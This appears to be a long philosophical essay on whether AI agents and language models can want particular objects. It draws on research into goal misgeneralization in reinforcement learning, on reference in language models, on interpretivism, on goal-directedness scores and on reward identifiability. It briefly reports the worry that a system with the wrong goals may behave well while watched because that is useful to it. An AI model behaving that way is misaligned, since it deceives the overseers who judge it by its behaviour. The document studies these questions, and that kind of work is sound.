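Each change to the weights depends on what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it got. Given the same random numbers, the two training runs would therefore produce identical networks. If the purpose of the reward decides what the agent wants, then these networks want different things, although the same images, actions and rewards shaped both. Externalists accept that identical systems can refer to different things when their surroundings differ. Here the surroundings are also the same, and the only difference is the reward rule for levels that never came up. That rule may determine what the researchers would count as success, but it is hard to see how it could determine what the agent wants.

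Later work supports the view that such training leaves the matter open. Langosco and colleagues had also trained an agent to reach a yellow object of one shape in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow object of another shape and a red one of the familiar shape, the agent mostly went for the yellow one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the object through an arbitrary colour channel of the image. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run, could change an agent's preference. The seed is part of an agent's causal history, but it has nothing to do with colours or shapes. If an agent's goal depended only on what earned the reward,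 all these agents would have the same goal.

Training can separate the candidate objects of a want if some of its levels separate them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which aims for good average performance, with training that aims to minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result on any level. They proved that an agent close to the best possible average can still pursue the wrong goal, because levels that separate the two goals may be too rare to affect the average much. Minimising the largest shortfall rules this out in their model, and methods based on it were more robust in small grid worlds, though not perfect. If every level puts the coin at the end, neither kind of training can separate wanting the coin from wanting to reach the end.

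### The cheese in the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers concluded that the network had several goals and pursued different ones depending on the maze.

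In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity followed the cheese when they moved it. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. When the researchers raised the activity at a square with no cheese, the mouse often went there, and it did so more readily when the square was near its usual route to the corner.

According to teleosemantics, if the channels have the function of marking where the cheese is, the researchers made the network misrepresent an empty square as containing cheese. A simple causal theory has more trouble describing the intervention, because the researchers caused the activity, not any cheese. But the channels may also have the function of directing the mouse, so that the activity means something like "go here" as well as "cheese here". Millikan argued that many simple representations both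 describe and direct. If these channels do too, the mouse that reached the empty square did what the activity directed but still failed to get any cheese.

Neither experiment shows an agent wanting a particular thing, and neither does the study with the useless key. Each level had a new coin and each maze a new piece of cheese, so training could at most have given the agents a notional want, for coins or for cheese in general. "The agent wants the coin" is therefore a less demanding claim than "the robot wants mug A". To want one particular coin, an agent would also need something like a tracker, and nothing in these tasks would have led training to produce one.

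### Names in language models

A language model has some connection to particular things through the names in its training text. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that such models represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the model's moves in the expected way. They add that the relations among a model's states may mirror relations in the world, but that different things can stand in the same relations, which is the starting point of the permutation argument. This evidence doesn't show how a model could refer to one person and not another.

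Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the history of words may fix what they refer to. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The tracks are not about anyone, but the same words are about Peano when Luke, who has read only that one false sentence about him, sends them in a text message. Like Kripke's speaker who is wrong about Gödel, Luke can refer to Peano because his use of the name goes back to Peano through other people's uses. A language model's training text also has such a history. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that this history is enough, since the model may also need to belong to the community that uses the name, and perhaps to have some minimal intention to use the name as others do.

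Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention and is no longer talking about the emperor. Koch argues that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, and that the design of a language model can do this instead. Training makes the model use words as its training texts use them, and the model cannot decide to give a name to something else. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that the model has no mental states, and on this view its names would still keep their reference.

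Ostertag objects that Kripke's chain consists of people who each intend to use a word with the same reference as the person before them. Without these intentions, the history connects the word "water" with oxygen just as it does with H₂O. Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists doesn't easily solve this problem, because chemists use "water" for impure samples as well as pure H₂O, and the purity they need depends on the experiment. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to explain how they could do so without beliefs or intentions. Ostertag leaves open whether language models have the intentions he thinks they need.

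Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that the names refer but rejects his argument. Green argues that models do not use words in just the same way as their training texts, because a model learns from statistics about words, which is apparently not how people learn to speak, and cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. This seems a weak objection to Koch. Many current models process images, and even for those that don't, Koch points out in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that people can refer to things they could never recognise. The mechanism may differ from the human one as long as it keeps the name attached to the same bearer.

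Green's own proposal relies on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is roughly the act of uttering words as part of a grammatical sentence. Green could utter a Swahili sentence about a dog without knowing what it means, and its noun would still refer to dogs. If dust settled on a table in the shape of the same sentence, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green thinks that they produce words with their usual meanings. Koch replies that a phatic act also requires an intention. Someone who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" has not uttered the English word, however good their grammar. If Koch is right, Green's proposal has to assume that models have intentions, which is the assumption it was meant to avoid.

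*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chain for a different reason. It argues that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, so what the writers were referring to makes no difference. On its account, the names still refer because the designers built the model to produce true answers, just as someone designed a thermostat to display the true temperature. The paper bases its account of training partly on ChatGPT's own answers, which are weak evidence about how ChatGPT works. The comparison with counting "and" also seems too weak to support the paper's conclusion about training. A model trained on many texts about Kant gives different answers about him from one trained on different texts, so training does pass on something of what people wrote about him.

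Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a language model's words refer at all. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that only the speaker's intention decides which. The intention need not be conscious; it is enough that the speaker's concept of the animal leads them to use the word. They argue that a model has no such concepts because it encodes "bat" with the same vector for both meanings. But the vector is the same only where the word enters the network. Later layers adjust it to the context, and Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that in one model the vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by meaning.

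Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that is harder to answer. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but completely different meanings, and whose members happen to produce the same texts as English speakers. A model trained on those texts would have exactly the same weights and outputs as one trained on the English texts. They conclude that a model responds to statistical patterns and not to meanings, and that attributing meanings to its outputs is a useful pretence. The argument resembles the one about the two CoinRun agents, but an externalist has a better reply to it, because the other community's words have a history with different things, whereas the two agents' histories contained the same coins in the same places.

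Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, suggests that the sceptics consider only one source of meaning. Words can get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, or from the language they belong to. Human speech has both sources, and Pepp argues that the output of language models has only the second. Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) defends the position in its title. An earlier draft, *What Determines the Reference of Names?* (2016), separates two easily confused ideas: that a name refers to something because the speaker is thinking of it, and that thinking of something requires a way to work out which thing it is. One could accept the first and reject the second. Both steps are needed for the mug robot to want A without being able to tell A from B.

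### From a word to a goal

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen or Koch are right, a model may still have no goals about anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. Koch's argument is meant to work for a system with no mental states, so it cannot show that the system has any. Goldstein and Levinstein also treat representation and wanting separately. They find strong evidence for representation in language models, but inconclusive evidence that the models have the stable dispositions to act that wanting requires.

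A name can have a causal history with a mug without guiding the mug robot's arm. Suppose that Ann calls her mug "Lisbon" and the robot's loudspeaker announces "I am fetching Lisbon". The name may refer to A because Ann gave it to A and the robot got it from her. But if the announcement is a recording that plays whenever the arm moves, the name has no influence on where the arm goes, and the arm may be heading for B. The code "ahead and left" does steer the arm, but it has no public history, since nobody gave it to the mug or passed it on. If it refers to A, it must do so through the camera and the tracker.

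A name can matter to a goal if it helps control what the system does. Suppose the robot stores "bring Lisbon", checks that instruction at every step, and uses the tracker to keep the name attached to A. The name then gives the robot a lasting representation of A that is not a description. If the robot puts the mugs down together and the tracker loses both, "Lisbon" may still refer to A, in which case picking up B would be a mistake. But the name would not help the robot find A. Like Luke with Peano, the robot could mean the right thing without being able to recognise it.

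Many agents built on language models receive their goals as instructions that stay in the prompt while they work. The history of a name in those instructions could help fix the object of an agent's want, provided that the name guides the agent's behaviour and isn't just repeated. A name that a model coins itself, a case Lederman and Mahowald discuss, has no earlier history to inherit.

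## Whether the best interpretation of behaviour settles what a system wants

Interpretivism starts with the whole robot and what it does in the kitchen, whereas externalist theories start with something inside the robot, such as a code or a name, and ask what it refers to. On the interpretivist view, a system wants something if the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns it that want, and no single internal state has to correspond to the want. The theory therefore looks promising for anyone who thinks the robot wants mug A even though none of its codes describes A for long.

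### The chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves. A player who knows the program can work through its instructions, which Dennett calls taking the design stance. The physical stance ignores what the parts are for and applies the laws of nature to the state of the machine. It is mostly useful for explaining breakdowns, such as when the computer is unplugged. The best chess computers were already too complicated in 1971 to predict by either method. A player could still work out the best move, given the aims of chess and the information the computer had, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

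The evidence for such an interpretation is what the system does, what information has reached it and what would be good for it. This evidence alone doesn't single out one interpretation. If a mouse runs away from some cheese, we may conclude that it doesn't want cheese or that it has seen a cat. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, we first change our view of what the system knows or how much it values various things. We give up the assumption that it is rational only in extreme cases.

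In 1971 Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether the computer really has desires, because the predictions are the same whatever we call its states. He also held that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. Taken strictly, this would make the robot's want depend on who is predicting its behaviour. Ann needs to think of the robot as wanting her mug in order to predict what it will do, but an engineer who can read its program does not.

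Other versions of the view make what a system wants depend less on the observer. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, uses an imaginary Ideal Interpreter to state the conjecture, which he finds in Dennett and Davidson, that there is no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and desires and the truth. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an interpretation by the accuracy of its predictions, the range of circumstances it covers and how easily people can derive predictions from it. An ancient thinker may have believed that apples fall because they want to reach the ground, but that was a bad explanation whatever the thinker thought of it.

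These standards also help with the objection, discussed in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that interpretivism might imply that thermometers have desires. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Ann's robot is a harder case to decide than a thermometer. Its program explains each movement, but Ann can also use "it wants to bring mug A" to predict in a moment that the robot will go round a chair, follow the mug if she slides it and try again if the gripper slips.

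### What Davidson and Lewis count as evidence

Donald Davidson asked how we could interpret a speaker if we knew nothing in advance about his language or beliefs. David Lewis later called this speaker Karl. Davidson's evidence was behaviour, especially which sentences Karl accepts in which circumstances. But whether Karl accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes. To deal with this, Davidson proposed the principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to assume that Karl is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. If Karl accepts "es regnet" when it is raining around him, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

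Davidson doubted that creatures without speech have beliefs, so he would not have applied this method to the mug robot. Even if the method did apply, an interpreter would need more than charity. Suppose someone secretly swaps the mugs and the robot brings B. The robot has made a mistake if it wanted A, but not if it wanted whichever mug was in front of it. An interpreter who only tried to avoid attributing mistakes would always choose the second interpretation, even for a robot that had followed A around the kitchen all morning.

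Lewis gave the interpreter far more evidence. Chalmers explains that this interpreter knows all the physical facts about Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis also proposed a form for recording the results. Each entry gives the time, a sentence expressing what Karl believes or desires, and how strongly he believes or desires it. The sentence may be in Karl's language or the interpreter's.

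This choice of language matters for the robot because an interpreter who writes the entries in English can use the name "mug A" even though the robot has no such name.

### Mug A in the best explanation

The robot may want to bring mug A, the object nearest the sink, or whatever is ahead and to its left. If nobody touches anything, all three hypotheses predict that the robot will start by going to A. If Ann slides A away from the sink and the arm follows, the second hypothesis fails. When the robot turns so that A is no longer on its left and still goes for A, the third fails too. The first hypothesis fits the whole errand. An interpreter could save the other two by saying that the robot changes its mind at each stage, but would then have to explain why every change favours the same mug.

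Under interpretivism, the report can be true even if the robot has no internal description of A, because the interpreter supplies the name "mug A" and the robot only has to behave in ways that the report explains well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the view requires no internal counterpart for each belief or desire.

Interpretivism can also answer the objection that the robot would have gone through the same states and fetched B if B had been in A's place. In that case, the best interpretation would have been that the robot wanted B. The interpretation can differ while the robot's states stay the same if the interpreter describes the robot together with its surroundings, as an interpreter must to predict which mug the robot will bring to the table.

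The theory doesn't make such reports too easy, either. A robot waiting to bring whatever mug is nearest the sink at noon will bring A if nobody moves the mugs, but it will bring B if Ann puts B nearest the sink just before noon. The hypothesis that it wants A therefore fits its behaviour in far fewer circumstances. Sosa's officer is similar, since he would stop wanting Smith to go first if a shorter soldier joined the platoon. An interpretivist can deny that the officer wants Smith in particular to go first and still say that Ann's robot wants A.

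### Notional worlds

Dennett later tried to separate what a believer contributes to a belief from what the surroundings contribute. In the essay "Beyond Belief", he introduced the notional world, roughly the world that a subject's internal organisation would fit best. A child who expects Santa Claus has a notional world with Santa Claus in it.

The mug robot's notional world has a mug ahead and to the left, but nothing in it makes that mug A. A kitchen with A in that place and a kitchen with B there would fit the robot's internal states equally well. The interpretation "it wants mug A" therefore combines the notional mug that the robot pursues with the real mug that happens to be in the corresponding place. Someone who described only the notional world would leave out which real mug is there, which is the fact Ann cares about.

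Dennett illustrated how the two can differ with the story of Tom, who is drugged in one Shakey's pizza parlour and wakes up in another that looks just like it. Tom doesn't know he has been moved, so some of his thoughts about "this place" are wrong, but he quickly corrects them once somebody tells him. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded as someone who wanted to build such a thinker. In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), he argued that we should choose the account of propositions that best describes the relations between believers, human or mechanical, and the objects around them.

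McCarthy wanted a formal language in which a machine could store beliefs like Tom's and correct them by changing only a few sentences. He suggested that, by default, a name used in two places should stand for the same thing unless there is reason to think otherwise. When such a reason turns up, the machine replaces the name with two different ones. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. McCarthy also thought that notional worlds could be partial and even contain hidden contradictions. For example, someone who wonders whether 189 is prime can imagine a world in which it is, although 189 is 7 times 27.

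A mug robot with McCarthy's rule would assume that "the object ahead and left" and "what is in the gripper" referred to one mug. If it learned of a swap, it would treat them as referring to two. This ability would be useful, but it doesn't settle which mug the robot wanted before it learned of the swap. McCarthy couldn't decide whether AI needed a solution to the puzzle of the two pizza parlours.

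### Names that a language model coins

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretivism to explain how a language model could refer to something by a newly invented name. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the purge that ended the Reign of Terror. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though no earlier text used it for him. In another example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so both the objects and their names are new.

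These cases are awkward for the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people meant but has no beliefs or desires of its own. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could supply the reference in some other way:

- The people who gave feedback during training might supply it, but models without such training seem able to coin names too.
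- The designers might have intended the model's words to refer. But if one team built a model to chat and another built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first model's words had meaning.
- The person who wrote the prompt might supply the intention, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers might give the words their meaning, but a frog whose croak before wet weather sounded like "rain" would still not be speaking English, however useful its croak was to listeners.

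On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a certain thing. This theory applies unchanged to language models if they have intentions. Interpretivism gives a reason to think they do, because beliefs and desires often explain their output more simply than their weights do. For example, if a model has made up the claim that a Professor Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it helps us predict that it will also say Lu's office is in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that coined names are some evidence that language models have attitudes, and they have some sympathy with the view that such names don't refer. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further and argue from ChatGPT's behaviour that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

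Neither example is quite like Ann's errand. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and died in the same purge, so those two facts do not single out Robespierre. If the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for whoever "Robespierre" stands for, the new name got its reference from an old one. The parts of the picture have no old names, but each has a stable description, namely its fixed place in a text that the model can reread. A better comparison would require the robot to coin a label for A and keep it attached to A while every description of A changed.

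### Quasi-desires and thought logs

Many philosophers reject interpretivism as a theory of real desire. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses its method only to define a new term, "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be interpreted, by a suitable scheme, as desiring it. This definition leaves open whether the system has real desires. Chalmers accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have a quasi-desire to cover the flat.

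Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that quasi-desires are too easy to attribute, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. Lederman and Mahowald would not grant ELIZA a desire, because treating it as a lookup table explains its mistakes better. Congdon also argues that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a language model's apparent beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions for a particular context than lasting attitudes. Chalmers thinks that a consistent core is enough for interpretation to begin. For the mug robot, the instability matters only if it affects the errand, because the robot can still want A even if the want lasts only five minutes.

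The thin sense of "want" is already close to a quasi-desire, but specifying its object is harder. Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability aims to produce a thought log, a running list of a system's goals and judgements inferred from its computations and surroundings. For a chess program, an entry might be "Goal: I win this game of chess". For Ann's robot, the log could contain the single goal "I bring mug A" throughout, or a series of goals, first about the object nearest the sink, then about the object ahead and to the left, and then about the object in the gripper.

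Chalmers suggests that an interpreter who doesn't know enough about the surroundings can usually replace objects with descriptions without losing much, for example by writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This works less well for the robot's mug. The description of water stays the same from one entry to the next, but the robot's descriptions of the mug change, so a log of them wouldn't show that all three goals concern one mug. To record this, the log needs either information about the kitchen or an entry for the tracker that connects the codes.

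### The same behaviour from different insides

The usual objection to interpretivism is that a system could behave in the right way for the wrong reasons. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could have said so far. Its replies might be as sensible as a person's, but few people would say it believes what it prints. Similarly, a robot could contain a table that lists a movement for every possible sequence of camera images. If the table were right, the robot's arm would follow A perfectly. On a strict behavioural interpretation, the robot would want A, although nothing inside it keeps track of a mug.

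Nobody could build such a table, because there are far too many possible image sequences. An interpretivist may also reply that desire would still explain the behaviour well. But the example shows that interpretivism depends on behaviour in a way many people find hard to accept. A more practical worry is that researchers see only a sample of what a system does. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals may behave well because this is useful to it, which is one reason they studied the system's activations as well as its moves in their grid.

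Lewis's version of interpretation can answer both worries because it counts the internal facts as evidence. Chalmers thinks a good theory will probably combine information (what brings a state about) with use (what the state then does). Goldstein and Levinstein likewise examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. For the robot, an interpreter could check that light from A keeps the tracker in place and that the tracker steers the arm. The lookup table would fail this test because it has no state that is both sustained by light from A and used to steer the arm.

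Internal evidence also needs interpreting. Chalmers describes a unit in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified the unit, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But other bridges could also activate it, so it did not clearly represent one particular bridge. Chalmers adds that probes are better suited to finding something like beliefs than to finding goals.

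### A score for pursuing a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives Dennett's idea a numerical form. Its score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

Imagine a mouse with an exit on its left and another on its right. Cheese lies at one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and the mouse can tell which. It takes the cheese side 80% of the time. To score the goal of getting cheese, we give that outcome a utility U of +1 and the other outcome −1. We then need a model of a mouse that pursues cheese with some degree of reliability β. The model should assume nothing beyond that, so it is as random as its success rate allows:

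P(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / [exp(β · U(left, s)) + exp(β · U(right, s))]

Here d is the direction the mouse takes and s is the side with the cheese. At β = 0 the model mouse chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more often it gets the cheese. The value that best predicts our mouse is β = ln 2, which gives the cheese side a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing:

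0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The score is measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always took the cheese side would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that chose at random would score 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because β can halve to compensate.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, since a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

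If the cheese is always on the left, getting the cheese and going left have the same utility for every choice, so both goals must score 0.19. But with the coin toss, the mouse goes left half the time overall, and the goal of going left predicts its choices no better than guessing, so that goal scores 0.

The same calculation can separate two of the mug robots. Suppose A starts on the left, and someone shuffles the mugs in front of the camera so that A ends up on either side equally often. Suppose also that a robot with a good tracker takes A 95% of the time, with or without the shuffle, and a robot without one always takes the mug on the left.

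| Robot | "Bring A", with shuffling | "Bring the mug on the left", with shuffling | Either goal, without shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tracker | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Without a tracker | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A researcher must record whether A arrived to compute the score for "bring A", but the robot needs no description of A. The measure can therefore support attributing a want for a particular mug on the basis of behaviour alone. Without the shuffle, it supports "bring A" and "bring the mug on the left" equally, and the robot without a tracker scores higher only because it is more reliable.

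Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score is objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this specific cheese or any cheese, and whether the mouse would run after a new piece that replaced the old one. One can always add another detail to a goal, and there is no general method for deciding where to stop. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

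An experiment could answer their question about the replacement, much as the shuffle does for the mugs, but the researcher has to think of the test first. The measure compares goals only across the goals and situations that somebody has specified, and some pairs of goals may lead to the same behaviour in every situation anyone could arrange.

### Willingness and capability

A low score may also mean a system is bad at getting what it wants. If there is no cheese in the maze, nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so the goal of getting cheese scores 0. As Rajcic and Søgaard point out, a mouse searching for the cheese then looks no different from one wandering about. The same would be true of the robot if someone had locked A in a cupboard it could not open.

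In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate willingness from capability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They set language models tasks that require gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, and use smaller subtasks to measure each model's ability at the parts. From this they estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. They found that most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities.

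Suppose the mug robot keeps track of a mug in 90% of tests and grips it in 70%. If these failures are independent, a robot that made full use of both abilities would bring A about 63% of the time. If it brings A on 60% of errands, tracking and gripping errors explain nearly all its failures. If it brings A on only 20%, something else is wrong, and perhaps it isn't pursuing A.

However, the method takes the goal as given. It tests how fully a system pursues "bring A", so a robot that was pursuing the mug on the left might get a good result whenever A was on the left. The method also has little evidence to use once the robot has put both mugs down and lost track of them. If the robot can't tell A from B, it will pick up A about half the time however much it wants A, so its choice isn't evidence for or against its wanting A.

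## How far the evidence can settle which object is wanted

Once Ann's robot has put the two mugs down together and lost track of them, we can't tell from its choice of mug whether it wants A. This could be ignorance, meaning that it does want A but we lack the evidence to find out. We are also ignorant when a closed door hides which mug the robot is holding, though in that case we could open the door. It could instead be indeterminacy, meaning that all the facts, including those nobody will ever know, leave "it wants A" and "it wants B" equally correct. Where exactly a hill ends is indeterminate in this way, and no survey could settle it, because nothing about the hill or our use of the word "hill" picks out one spot.

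A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies Quine's and Davidson's arguments for indeterminacy to Chalmers's thought log. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there is no single correct log, and the entries in any log depend on choices the interpreter has already made. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints. Before choosing between these, we need to know how much indeterminacy there is and whether any of it affects which mug the robot wants.

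### Swapping the mugs in the interpretation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might stand for rabbits, attached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in rabbits' lives. Quine and Hilary Putnam later gave a more general argument, usually called the permutation argument. Putnam showed that "a cat is on a mat" could keep its truth value even if "cat" referred to cherries and "mat" to trees, if the rest of the language were reinterpreted to match.

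Suppose that mug A is in the robot's gripper and mug B is on the counter. The program has a code *t* for the mug it is tracking, and codes for "in the gripper" and "on the counter". On the normal interpretation N, *t* stands for A. Now let π be the rule that exchanges A and B and leaves everything else as it is. We get a swapped interpretation S by applying π to everything:

S(t) = π(N(t))

S(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ N(F)}, for every predicate F

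The code *t* now stands for B. But "in the gripper" now applies to B as well, because it applies to any mug whose twin is in the gripper.

| | Normal interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| *t* stands for | A | B |
| "in the gripper" applies to | A | B |
| "on the counter" applies to | B | A |
| "*t* is in the gripper" | true | true |
| "*t* is on the counter" | false | false |

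This works for every predicate. Since π sends different things to different things, N(t) belongs to N(F) exactly when S(t) belongs to S(F). Relations such as "next to" work the same way if we apply π to both members of each pair. Every sentence the robot could store therefore keeps its truth value, so no list of true sentences, however long, can show that *t* stands for A.

The swap doesn't change which event would fulfil the robot's want. Suppose its goal is "*t* is on the table". On the swapped interpretation, *t* refers to B, and B counts as "on the table" in the new sense exactly when A is on the table in the ordinary sense. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows at most that the robot might have a peculiar want about B, namely that B's twin should arrive. It doesn't show that we could equally well say the robot wants to bring mug B. Ann gets her own mug on either interpretation,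 but the argument is still a problem for the claim that the robot's want is about A itself.

The obvious reply is that *t* stands for A because light from A produced the code and light from B did not. Putnam answered that a causal theory is just more theory, because we can also reinterpret the word "causes" so that B "causes" the code in the new sense. The sentence "*t* stands for whatever caused it" is then true on the swapped interpretation too.

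David Lewis and Michael Devitt thought this answer missed the point. The causal theorist claims that causation itself, not a sentence about causation, connects the code with the mug. Reinterpreting the word "causes" does not change where the light came from. This seems right, but someone can still ask why reference should depend on causation rather than on the relation that "causes" would stand for after the swap.

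Lewis's own solution was that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. The things on the table share a location, whereas a thing has the swapped property if it is on the table, unless it is A or B, in which case its twin must be on the table. Lewis held that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one that assigns the more natural properties. Putnam could reinterpret the word "natural" as well, but the reply about "causes" applies again, because the correct interpretation depends on which properties are natural, not on what we call them. But Lewis's solution requires us to accept that this ranking of properties exists in the world itself.

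Mug A is no more natural than its twin, so naturalness can't directly settle which mug is wanted. It helps only by ruling out the strange predicates that the swapped interpretation needs. Anyone who accepts either reply can reject that interpretation. Quine's original alternatives are harder to exclude, because wherever A goes, its attached parts go too. But a robot that brought all of A's parts, still attached, would have brought A, so nobody in the kitchen needs to decide between A and its attached parts.

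### Different rewards, same behaviour

A narrower argument comes from research on inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. This research usually describes a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent might take, and assumes that the agent seeks the largest total. Often several reward functions explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no method that uses only records of that behaviour can tell them apart.

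The best-known example is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state of the world, with 0 for states in which the task is over. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it, the new reward for going from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

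Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose mug A can be in three states: on the counter, in the gripper, or delivered to the table, which ends the errand. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 for the gripper and 0 for the other two states. The first reward function rewards only delivery.

| Step | R₁ | Added by shaping | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick A up | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep holding A | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
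| Put A back on the counter | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Deliver A to the table | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Delivering the mug at once is still best under R₂, because each further step of holding it has a reward of −0.1, although we might conclude from R₂ alone that the robot wants to get hold of the mug and places no value on delivering it. From the counter, picking A up and delivering it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under R₁ and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under R₂. In general, the amounts added at successive steps cancel, so every plan from a given starting state *s*₀ changes in value by the same −Φ(*s*₀).

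Shaping therefore changes which stage of the errand earns the reward, but it cannot make it better to bring mug B than mug A. Skalse and colleagues note that shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment, not only the one where we watched the agent. If "want" has its thin sense, it is hard to see what difference remains between the two robots.

Another kind of ambiguity does affect the mug. Suppose a robot reaches for the mug on the left without being able to tell which it is, and A is there on half of all mornings. Let *a* be the reward for getting A and *b* the reward for getting B. The expected reward for reaching left is then

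½a + ½b

When A is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the expected reward for reaching left is ½ if only A earns a reward (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), if only B does (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), or if either mug earns ½. The expected reward for reaching right is the same, so nothing the robot does on those mornings shows whether it wants A, B or any mug. If someone now puts A on the left nine mornings out of ten, the expected reward for reaching left becomes 0.9, 0.1 or ½, respectively. A robot that had learned the new odds would reach left if it wanted A and right if it wanted B.

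Skalse and colleagues use the term "redistribution" for this moving of reward between an action's possible outcomes. They prove that if enough actions lead to different outcomes in the new environment than in the old, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour may imply almost anything about behaviour in the new environment. The result depends on attaching rewards to outcomes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* attaches them only to states and actions, so it finds that potential shaping is the only remaining ambiguity.

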